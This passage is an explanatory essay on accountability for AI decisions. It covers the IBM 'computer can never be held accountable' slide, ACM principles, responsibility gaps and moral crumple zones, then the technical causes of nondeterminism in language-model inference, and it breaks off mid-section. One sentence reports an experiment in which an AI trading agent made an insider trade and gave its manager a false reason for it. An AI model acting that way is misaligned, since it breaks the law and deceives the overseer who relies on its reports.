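# Can a named person be responsible for an AI decision that can be repeated but not explained?

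## What are the responsible-person rule, repeatability and explainability?

The responsible-person rule requires an identifiable person to answer for each decision an automated system makes. Versions of it appear in professional codes, company policies and laws, and cover systems that score loan applications, screen job candidates or rank patients for treatment. Here, answering for a decision means being able and obliged to justify it.

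It is easy to see how a person could answer for a machine's decision when the machine follows written rules, because the person can point to the rule. Many current systems are instead neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a training process has adjusted to fit past examples. Often nobody, including the builders, can work out the reason for a decision from those numbers. Some of these systems still give the same answer whenever the same case is entered. The question is whether a person can answer for a decision that can be reproduced but not explained.

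The matter has become more pressing as software does more unsupervised work. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe AI systems that already delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents. In their view, the central question is now who is accountable when such systems make wrong decisions, rather than whether the systems are ready to make consequential ones.

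### A slide and two principles

The best-known statement of the rule is in a photograph of a sheet of paper, usually described as a slide from a 1979 IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision".

Its origin is unclear. As far as Willison (2025) could establish in *A computer can never be held accountable*, the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a post by the Twitter user @bumblebike. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) gives the day as the 17th. @bumblebike said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later said that a flood in 2019 had destroyed it. Jonty Wareing, who looked into the story, told Willison that someone had found the page among their father's work papers. Wareing also wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where the archivist Max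 Campbell searched the collection several times without finding it. That may mean little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. *AI decision-making*, an article by Bonderud on IBM's website, nonetheless opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

The sheet itself provides some further evidence, because text from other pages shows faintly through the paper. Contributors to a Metabunk forum discussion, whose title begins *IBM*, collected this text. In one passage, headed "The computer mandate", the computer's authority is whatever its social environment grants it, its responsibility is to perform what the programmer has directed, and its accountability is "none whatsoever". Another lists "travesties", including "computer as manager" and "computer as god". One contributor concluded that the sheet was more likely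 to be an internal document, perhaps a workshop handout, than an elaborate hoax. That seems right, since a hoaxer would be unlikely to invent text for other pages. But only one person's word supports the year and the occasion, and nobody has shown that the sentence was ever IBM policy.

The argument does not depend on who wrote it, though. It leaves out a premise, that only something capable of being held accountable may make a management decision. With that premise, the argument leads to a ban on the machine deciding at all. The responsible-person rule, as people now invoke it, is weaker because it lets the machine decide on the condition that a human answers for the result. A participant in the *IBM* discussion moved from the ban to the condition by objecting that whoever delegates authority to the tool "is certainly accountable".

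The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, took a different position in 2017. Its US policy council (USACM) published seven principles for automated decisions that January, and ACM's American and European policy bodies issued a joint statement in May, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The third principle in USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) makes institutions responsible for what their algorithms decide, even when nobody can feasibly give a detailed account of how a result came about. The fourth only encourages institutions to produce explanations. Two others call for institutions to record models, data and decisions for later audit, and to test their models rigorously. An institution is therefore responsible for a decision even if it cannot explain it, but the lack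 of an explanation does not by itself breach the principles.

ACM kept that clause when it revised the principles five years later. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) add that organisations are responsible for "entire systems as deployed in their specific contexts", not only for the separate parts. They also want records good enough for others to replicate a result where someone suspects harm. They leave legal liability (a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty) to law and public policy.

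A third formulation again gives a person responsibility, but with a narrower job. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, asks organisations to offer the public a route to redress and to "designate an internal role for the person" who must put harms right in good time. It says that some human is always ultimately responsible, and that "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. But in a passage that *Making algorithms accountable* reproduces, Diakopoulos and Friedler explain that they are making no claim about legal responsibility; they mean redress, public dialogue and "internal authority for change". They are stricter than ACM on explanation, since they want every algorithmic decision to be explicable in non-technical terms to the people it affects, so a company running an inscrutable network could satisfy ACM's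 accountability principle but not theirs.

Organisations do not always fill even this modest role. In *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, Kanellopoulos (2018) put a set of questions based partly on these principles to a large bank, about an algorithm that sorted users of its web and mobile platforms by digital literacy. The bank had full control over its data, but it had no formal process for dealing with users whom the algorithm harmed or frustrated, and no person or role responsible for making sure the algorithm worked as planned. This is a single case with low stakes, but banks have more practice than most firms at assigning responsibility.

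The slide, the ACM principle and the designated role differ on who is responsible and for what. The slide reserves management decisions for humans, so a human manager is responsible for each one. The ACM principle makes the institution responsible, without naming an individual, for the decisions and, explicitly since 2022, for the whole deployed system. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues want an individual inside the institution to be responsible for repairing the system's harms, even if that person did not make, see or approve any of the decisions that caused them. A firm can meet one of these demands while ignoring the others, and a good deal of disagreement about "human accountability" comes from people having different demands in mind.

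### Four properties that come apart

People who defend an automated decision tend to cite whichever good quality the system has, such as always giving the same answer or nearly always being right. These are different qualities, and each needs a careful definition.

A system is repeatable if the same version f always gives the same output f(x) for the same input x. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) treats the outputs of machine-learning systems as distributions over possible outcomes. For a repeatable system, the distribution for each input has only one outcome. A frozen model, whose parameters do not change while it is in use, can be repeatable for years, but comparing outputs from before and after an update means comparing two different systems.

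"Same output" is also ambiguous. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates a transaction, looks up the customer and decides whether to raise an alert. On a second run, the agent may reach the same decision after making the same checks in a different order or consulting different information, and the decision alone does not show which. A replay (a second run of a recorded decision to check that the result matches) is therefore informative only if whoever runs it states which conditions they held fixed and which parts of the result they compared.

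A system is explainable if a person can be given a true account, in terms they understand, of why it produced its output. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes an explainable system as one that supplies reasons or evidence that the individual user can understand and that correctly reflect the process that generated the output (NIST, 2021). These conditions can fail separately. A printout of every parameter in a neural network is true but tells the reader nothing. Reasons can also be clear but false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI trading agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it, and warns that an agent's stated rationale "is not a record of why it acted". Baeza-Yates and Matthews also distinguish explanations from after-the-fact rationalisations, and add that in some settings a wrong explanation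 may be worse than none. An account produced after the event, by a separate method or by the model itself, is usually called a post hoc explanation, whether or not it is true.

Some decisions also go unexplained even though they could be explained. USACM lists economic and social causes of opacity, such as trade secrecy, alongside the technical one. A lender that keeps a simple formula secret from its competitors could still explain every refusal. The hard case is a lender that is willing to explain its decisions but can't.

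A system's accuracy is how often its outputs match the truth, or the later outcome, across many cases, so an accuracy figure doesn't show whether the system was right in any one case. The philosopher Trystan Goetze makes this point in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), which begins with the IBM slide and argues that even the most accurate system may err, that a technically correct output may still do harm, and that somebody needs to be accountable in both cases.

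Finally, a system is consistent across similar cases if small differences between inputs, of a kind that should matter little, lead to only small differences in outputs. Unlike repeatability, which concerns one applicant scored twice, consistency concerns two applicants who are nearly alike.

A few examples of imaginary lenders are enough to show that none of the four properties implies any of the others.

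- A lender that refuses everybody is repeatable, consistent and very easily explained. It is also wrong about every applicant who would have repaid, so none of those three properties guarantees accuracy.
- A lender that draws lots can give each loser a true and simple reason, namely that their number did not come up. A second draw would favour other people, and two applicants with identical finances may fare differently, so explainability guarantees neither repeatability nor consistency.
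- Suppose a lender adds a small random amount, drawn afresh each morning, to everybody's score. It can remain accurate overall and treat similar people similarly on any given day, yet an applicant near the line may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Accuracy and consistency do not bring repeatability.
- A frozen model may be right in 95 cases out of 100 and still contain a sharp edge somewhere, at which one more pound of income turns approval into refusal. It is repeatable and accurate without being consistent.
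- Another frozen neural network may have no such edges and an excellent record, and still offer no reason for anything. Repeatability, accuracy and consistency, even all together, do not add up to an explanation.

The two properties that matter most for the responsible-person rule are repeatability and explainability, and everyday life supplies a system for each combination.

| | Explainable | Not explainable |
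|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | An income-tax calculator that applies published rates | A car-park camera that reads number plates with a frozen neural network |
| Not repeatable | Random selection for an extra search at an airport | A chatbot that chooses its words partly by chance |

The tax calculator is the easy case. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) says that in systems of this type, the same inputs and rules give the same decision, and anyone who has both can reconstruct the result. The chatbot is in the opposite corner of the table. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) acknowledges that one prompt to a language model can yield different completions, and handles this by storing each response and playing it back. Playback shows what the model originally produced, but not whether it would produce it again. Engineers can do more to make a model's responses repeatable than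 the chatbot's place in the table suggests.

The airport search shows that people can accept a decision nobody could reproduce, as long as they know how it was made. The number-plate camera is the reverse case, because it always reads the same photograph the same way, even when the reading is wrong. Telling a driver who was fined for another car's offence that the camera would make the same mistake again does not explain the mistake.

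### The lender

Refusing a loan is a more serious decision than issuing a parking fine, but it can belong in the same cell of the table. In an invented but ordinary case, a lender uses a frozen neural network to score applications for personal loans. The network takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender refuses anyone below 0.50. One applicant scores 0.47. The lender's staff run the application again, then a thousand times more, and get 0.47 every time. The network outputs no reason for the score, and nobody at the lender can find one.

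Joan Pryce, the lender's head of consumer credit, approved the network for use. She read the results of its validation, the tests of whether it performed well enough for this purpose, and signed a form. This sign-off, a recorded approval by a person, was for the system, and she has never seen this application.

Bonderud, drawing on the consultant Guy Pearce, counts AI lending among the low-stakes uses because the worst outcome is a borrower who defaults and has to be pursued. This considers only the harm to the lender and leaves out applicants who are wrongly refused. Wrongful refusals don't appear in the lender's losses either, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

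The refusal already violates the slide's standard, at least if refusing a loan is a management decision. ACM's standard requires the lender as an institution to answer, without necessarily naming Pryce. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues would want the applicant to be able to complain to someone with the authority to correct a mistake, who could be Pryce or a colleague in another department. The responsible-person rule requires a human being to answer for this particular refusal, and the obvious candidate is Pryce, the manager who approved the network for use on applicants. So the applicant writes to her and asks why. She can truthfully reply that the network did well in its tests, that she approved it because of those results, and that it would give the same score tomorrow, but this doesn't explain why the score was 0.47.

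## Why should a named person answer for a machine's decision?

The refused applicant's letter takes it for granted that Joan Pryce owes somebody an answer. But she only approved the network, so this needs an argument. The usual one has three premises:

1. If a decision seriously affects people, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. The machine that made the decision cannot do the answering.
3. If many people contributed to the decision and nobody has picked one of them out, usually none of them answers.

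The conclusion that an identifiable person should answer doesn't strictly follow, because an organisation could answer instead. Some critics also doubt that naming a person produces any answers.

"Answering" for a decision has a fairly exact meaning in political science. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition from Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to question the actor. The actor has a duty to justify what it did, and the forum can enforce that duty by asking questions, passing judgement and sometimes imposing sanctions. Any such arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. The lender has settled very little of this. Pryce's form records that she approved the network, but it gives applicants no right to question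 her.

The case for the first premise is easiest to see by comparison with a human lender. Goetze points out that someone turned down by a financial adviser can ask for the reasons and, if they are bad, take them to a supervisor or a regulator. The applicant can also volunteer a fact that nobody asked about, such as being a student who qualifies for a special offer, whereas an automated system can consider only the inputs its designers provided for. Van Oosterum (2025), in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a related argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh that people have a strong interest in finding their way through the rules that govern them and in getting mistakes corrected. Van Oosterum also notes that human advisers may give reasons they made up afterwards. But an applicant can still challenge a made-up reason, and the adviser then has to defend it or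 back down.

### Can the machine answer for itself?

The second premise says that a machine can neither give an account of itself nor suffer a sanction. Andy Masley challenges the part about sanctions in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He thinks people who repeat the IBM sentence mean only that nobody can punish a computer socially. He agrees that nobody can, but says punishment is just a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one. Engineers can watch a computer constantly, open it up, rewrite it or scrap it, and it would be monstrous for an employer to do any of this to an employee. He discusses a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco, and estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave before anybody reads the number plate, whereas Waymo's cars carry its name and bad publicity costs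 the company money.

This account of how to prevent accidents is largely right. Repeatability strengthens it, because a frozen model that handles a test case correctly today will handle the same case correctly tomorrow, which nobody can promise of a driver. But the cat example depends on the harm being visible. The lender's wrongful refusals stay hidden, so they bring no bad publicity and give the lender little reason to correct the network. Correcting it would also do nothing for the applicant it has already refused. And in Masley's own example, people do the correcting, under pressure from other people, so somebody at the company has to have that job.

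A reader who commented on Masley's post raised the other half of the premise. People may use "accountable" to mean that someone can explain the decision. The reader wrote that a driver's memory of an accident is partly reconstructed but starts from thoughts the driver actually had, whereas an AI's explanation of itself may have no connection with its computation. The lender's network produces no explanation of its decisions.

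### Control and knowledge

Even if a human has to answer for a machine's decision, it may be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for holding someone responsible. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to choose their action from real alternatives. Under the knowledge condition, they must have known, or been in a position to know, the relevant facts about what they were doing. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with some machines nobody meets these conditions.

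He starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Society accepts that no one was at fault and bears the loss collectively.

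Next, Matthias considers a machine that goes on learning while people use it. His example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system has changed its own parameters since it left the factory. Even a mathematical proof that its average waiting time will eventually reach the best achievable would allow for any number of errors along the way. Nobody else had enough control over what the lift did either. Holding any of these people responsible would be unjust, so there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow reached a similar result by elimination. As van Oosterum summarises his argument, blaming the engineers or the operators is unreasonable, and blaming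 the machine is implausible.

Pryce comes fairly close to meeting the control condition. Her network is frozen, so the network that gave the score of 0.47 is exactly the one she approved. Unlike the lift, it has not changed since. She could have refused to sign, or approved the network for small loans only, and she can still ask for it to be withdrawn.

Knowledge is harder to obtain. Matthias explains that people can study a neural network's behaviour only by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. Because the network is repeatable, each trial shows what the current version will always do with that input. But Pryce cannot try every possible applicant in advance, and she cannot learn the reason for a score from any single trial.

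She does have the validation results. Matthias dismisses such evidence in a footnote because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is "not a guarantee against errors" and so, he thinks, no useful answer to the question of responsibility. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. On the usual definition, people are negligent if they expose others to a risk they could have foreseen and reasonably avoided, and they can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Van Oosterum applies this to the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she crossed a road where pedestrians were not allowed. The car's software made no allowance for people who cross illegally, although about 78% of Americans admit to having done so. Uber could have predicted that people would step into the road, even though nobody there could have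 predicted this collision.

On this view there is no gap, because the people who designed and deployed the machine chose the risk. Statistics are then the right evidence about Pryce's decision to approve the system. If the tests suggested that the network would refuse one good applicant in 20, she accepted that rate, and it is fair to ask her whether she should have. The tests can't show whether this applicant is the one in 20, so Matthias's footnote is right about the individual refusal, though wrong about the approval of the system.

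Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, closes the responsibility gap without requiring negligence. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and go home. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what he did, even if everyone already knows that he drove carefully. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. By this test, an accident with an autonomous vehicle makes many people answerable, including engineers, testers, safety consultants and users. Their number doesn't reduce what each of them owes, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them.

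Kiener finds many responsible people where Matthias finds none. He admits that nobody can practically hold all of them to account, and that singling out one would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone who openly takes responsibility gives everyone else permission to hold them answerable, which removes the arbitrariness. This is a good argument for the responsible-person rule, and a better one than the argument from the gap. Pryce's signature could work in this way, provided she understood that she was volunteering to be held answerable.

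### Many hands

Long before Kiener's crowd appeared in the philosophy of AI, Thompson (1980) described it in the study of government as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in 1996, in an essay that Cooper and colleagues revisit. She listed three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many people helped make it, from programmers to corporate executives, that it was hard to see the part played by those who mattered most.

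At the lender, too, many people contributed to the decision. One team chose the past loans used to train the network, another trained it, a third validated it, someone in finance set the cut-off at 0.50, and Pryce signed. Each can truthfully say that the refusal depended on the others.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that individuals escape responsibility too easily in such cases. If the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" clears one official, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been sufficient for the result. He also advises describing the result narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but much easier to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the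 well. Failing to foresee a particular blunder does not excuse an executive who should have known that blunders of that kind were likely.

This recovers a good deal of individual responsibility, but Thompson thinks the blame assigned to individuals still adds up to less than the damage a large organisation can do. He therefore proposes that after a failure, an organisation should name particular people as overseers, to watch how it works and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure. Overseers must know the organisation well and be independent enough to resist pressure. These requirements conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues and friends.

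Thompson's evidence includes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately blamed no individuals. His 2014 article *Responsibility for Failures of Government* argues that this weakened the commission's recommendations. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who should have shared it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning. One political scientist's reading of one inquiry suggests why names matter even to people with no interest in punishment, but it does not test the rule.

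ACM's principles allow the lender itself to be named as responsible. An organisation can pay compensation and reform itself, and blaming it avoids being unfair to a junior employee. Thompson accepts this and supports fining organisations. He objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did, and because individuals will have to carry out the reforms anyway. Naming the person at the top can also be inadequate, since a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else responsible. It seems sensible for the lender to pay and for a person inside it to have to answer for the decision.

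### Blame without power

More worryingly, the named person may have no power and be there to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system protects the system instead, by taking the blame for events largely outside the operator's control.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had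 chosen not to shut the reactor down.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is closer to the responsible-person rule. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors iced up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish observes that this rule stayed the same for decades while software took over most of the flying.

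The Uber crash followed the same pattern. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been looking down, with criminally negligent homicide but, as van Oosterum notes, did not charge Uber.

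Operators do not always take the blame. In the Therac-25 accidents, the software and the manufacturer were blamed instead. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the press heard of them. Her cases are a handful of famous disasters, so they show that crumple zones occur, but not how often.

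People can also serve as crumple zones in less dramatic decisions. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human rubber-stamps the machine's decisions. A border guard in the European Union has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that police officers get much longer to assess an algorithm's suggestion that they search somebody. Yet the officer, unlike the software's developers, is personally liable for mistakes. Having a human approve the decision can also help the organisation avoid the law, since rules on fully automated decisions may no longer apply.

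Wagner gives seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, poor qualifications for the task, little support and incomplete information, has to adapt to the machine, and hardly ever overrules it. The seventh sign is heavy personal liability, because the more blame a job carries, the more likely the employer created it to absorb blame. This complicates any attempt to make the responsible-person rule work through penalties alone.

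Neither Elish nor Wagner gives a reason against naming someone. Wagner wants people in these positions to have more power and to accept more liability with it. Their cases do, however, rule out naming whoever is nearest. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on the lender's refusals all day is a crumple zone by almost every one of Wagner's signs. Pryce is less of one, since she had the test results and could have declined to sign. But if the directors would have launched the network whatever she wrote on the form, she is a crumple zone too. Even time and authority may not be enough if experiments show that human reviewers miss a system's errors anyway.

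### Robodebt

Responsibility failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme even though its method, unlike that of an inscrutable neural network, could be explained. The government used the scheme to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings unless they provided evidence otherwise.

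In an invented example, someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for 20 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining six fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation spreads the year's $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. It therefore counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and produces a debt that the person does not owe.

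Anybody who put in the same figures would get the same debt, and the reason for it was easy to follow, but raising debts this way was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme began, and members of the appeals tribunal later rejected debts calculated by averaging, yet the scheme went on for years. The Royal Commission that reported on it in 2023 criticised former ministers and senior officials by name. It also recommended referring certain individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings, in a chapter it kept out of the published report.

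The scheme's rule could be explained, and the people in charge were known before the Royal Commission, since the departments had ministers and permanent heads throughout. This was not enough, because nobody with the authority to stop the scheme would deal with the objections while the debt notices were still going out.

The rule's simplicity did help its critics, though, because they could point to the averaging and say exactly what was wrong with it. A critic of the lender's network has nothing comparable to point to.

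### Four demands

Robodebt met some of the demands that people make in the name of responsibility and failed others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) found the responsibility gap to be similarly mixed, and split it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For the responsible-person rule, a more practical division is into four demands:

- **Identification:** people can find out who the responsible person is.
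- **Authority:** that person can change the system or stop it.
- **Justification:** that person can give good reasons for the decision.
- **Redress:** somebody can make that person put things right or bear a penalty.

Applicants don't need an explanation of the network to identify who is responsible, only a name they can find. The named person doesn't need one to have the authority to stop the system. Repair is more difficult because engineers who don't know why the network marks good applicants down can't go straight to the fault, but they can still retrain the network and test it again.

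Redress also seems possible without anyone learning where 0.47 came from. The lender can have a member of staff reconsider the application, and can lend the money or pay compensation. Penalising Pryce personally is different if the penalty depends on fault, because somebody then has to show what she did wrong. But that would depend more on what she read, ignored and signed than on how the network produced its result.

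That leaves justification, the demand that most clearly seems to need an explanation. Kiener would disagree, because he holds that being answerable is different from being able to explain in detail, and that the lorry driver can meet his duty in a sentence or two. But the driver is answering for his own driving, which he knows about. The applicant wants to know what in the application counted against them and whether it should have, but Pryce has reasons only for approving the network. Goetze accepts the consequence that the people behind a system should be available to explain its decisions, and should replace the system if it is unexplainable. Pryce can keep her network only if good reasons for using a system can also serve as good reasons for what it decides.

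## Can an AI decision be repeated exactly?

Joan Pryce told the applicant that the network would give the same score tomorrow. This is usually true of a scoring model that runs on one machine and whose parameters no longer change. The network multiplies the applicant's income, debts and payment history by its parameters, adds the products, and repeats these steps on the totals until it produces a single number. No step involves chance, so the same computer running the same software does the same arithmetic and gets 0.47 again.

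The promise would be much harder to keep if the lender used a language model that read the application and wrote "approve" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software normally picks one partly by chance, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt can still produce different text.

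### Sums that depend on their order

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. This format can represent both very large and very small values, but the computer often has to round the result of an addition.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with numbers that have only three significant digits. In this format 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits to store. Now suppose the computer has to add 23.4 twice, rounding to the nearest value it can store each time:

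- If it starts with the large number, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, and 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4, which it stores as 1270.
- If it starts with the small ones, 23.4 + 23.4 gives 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which it stores as 1280.

Real computers keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a large language model does billions of additions for each token. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

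The usual explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next doesn't apply to language models, according to Thinking Machines Lab. That explanation is that GPUs, the chips that run most large neural networks, divide a sum among many processing cores, which add their parts in the order they finish. The lab says the operations that generate text ordinarily don't add numbers in order of finishing. When the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

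The number of other people using the service does change. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and its software divides up the arithmetic in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a request needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone, one core computes *a* + *b* while the other computes *c* + *d*, and the chip then adds the two results. If there are four requests in the batch, both cores are already busy, so a single core adds all four numbers from left to right. The two methods are equivalent in ordinary mathematics, but on a computer their results may differ in the last digit.

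No information passes from one person's request to another's. The server would return identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But no user can arrange that, so the variation looks random to each user.

The last digits of a score from Pryce's network may differ if the lender scores an application on its own on Tuesday and in a batch of 500 on Friday. This can't affect the outcome for someone with 0.47, but it could move an applicant from just under 0.50 to just over it. Scoring every application on its own would remove the problem and take little extra computing, since the network is small.

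### From one digit to a different answer

A difference in the last digit rarely changes which token has the highest score, because the leading token is usually well ahead. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can swap them. The model computes every later token from the text so far, so after one swap it continues a different text.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, first one at a time and then on a server handling six requests a second. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. Once they diverged, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

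The Thinking Machines experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". Near-ties between candidate tokens later in the text caused further differences.

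Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the first swap was harmless. A near-tie between "approve" and "refuse" would not be.

### Three ways of fixing the order

The company solved the problem by rewriting the operations so that the chip adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call such operations batch-invariant. With them, all 1,000 completions were identical.

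Batch-invariant software is slower because it can't choose the quickest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. One GPU took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after some improvement. The company had not tried very hard to make it fast. Even so, taking about 60% longer matters a lot to a firm that rents its GPUs by the hour, and the slowdown affects everybody on the server, including users who don't care whether their answers are repeatable.

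Gond and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by checking the text after it is generated. Their system, LLM-42, first generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way. It then recomputes them in one pass of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions match, the user receives the tokens. If they differ, the system keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results of the fast computation with those from the check, because small errors in them could affect later tokens. Each check yields at least one final token, so the process cannot get stuck.

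Only requests that need repeatability go through the check. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be repeatable, the server produced 911 tokens a second. It produced 931 with no repeatability guarantee and about 415 with batch-invariant operations. When every request had to be repeatable, the system recomputed at most 11% of the tokens across eight workloads.

Zhao and colleagues got worse results with LLM-42 on other models. It threw away 18% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suggest that a rounding error in Qwen3-30B-A3B can change which parts a token goes through, and that this would alter the calculation much more than a change in the last digit. In their tests, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant operations when all requests needed repeatability, whereas Gond and colleagues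 had found it faster on all but one workload. The two groups used different models and server software, so both results may be right.

Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt by itself, then generates the answers in batches with a fixed number of places, 256 in most of the tests, filling empty places with dummy tokens. CoRun can keep the fast operations because most of them give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch size doesn't change. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with CoRun.

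The dummy tokens waste little computation on a busy server but more on a quiet one. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant operations once the batch had more than 64 places. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend it for large jobs in which everything must be repeatable, and LLM-42 for services where only a few requests need it or where demand varies. They prove that CoRun's output doesn't depend on the other requests, provided the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. They tested this on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens per prompt.

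### Medical device documents

Most organisations use language models run by another company, so they can't install any of these remedies. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models that customers use in this way. The models had to judge whether the public documents for a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement, and give a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. In October 2026 Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each model through two services, five times a day on two days.

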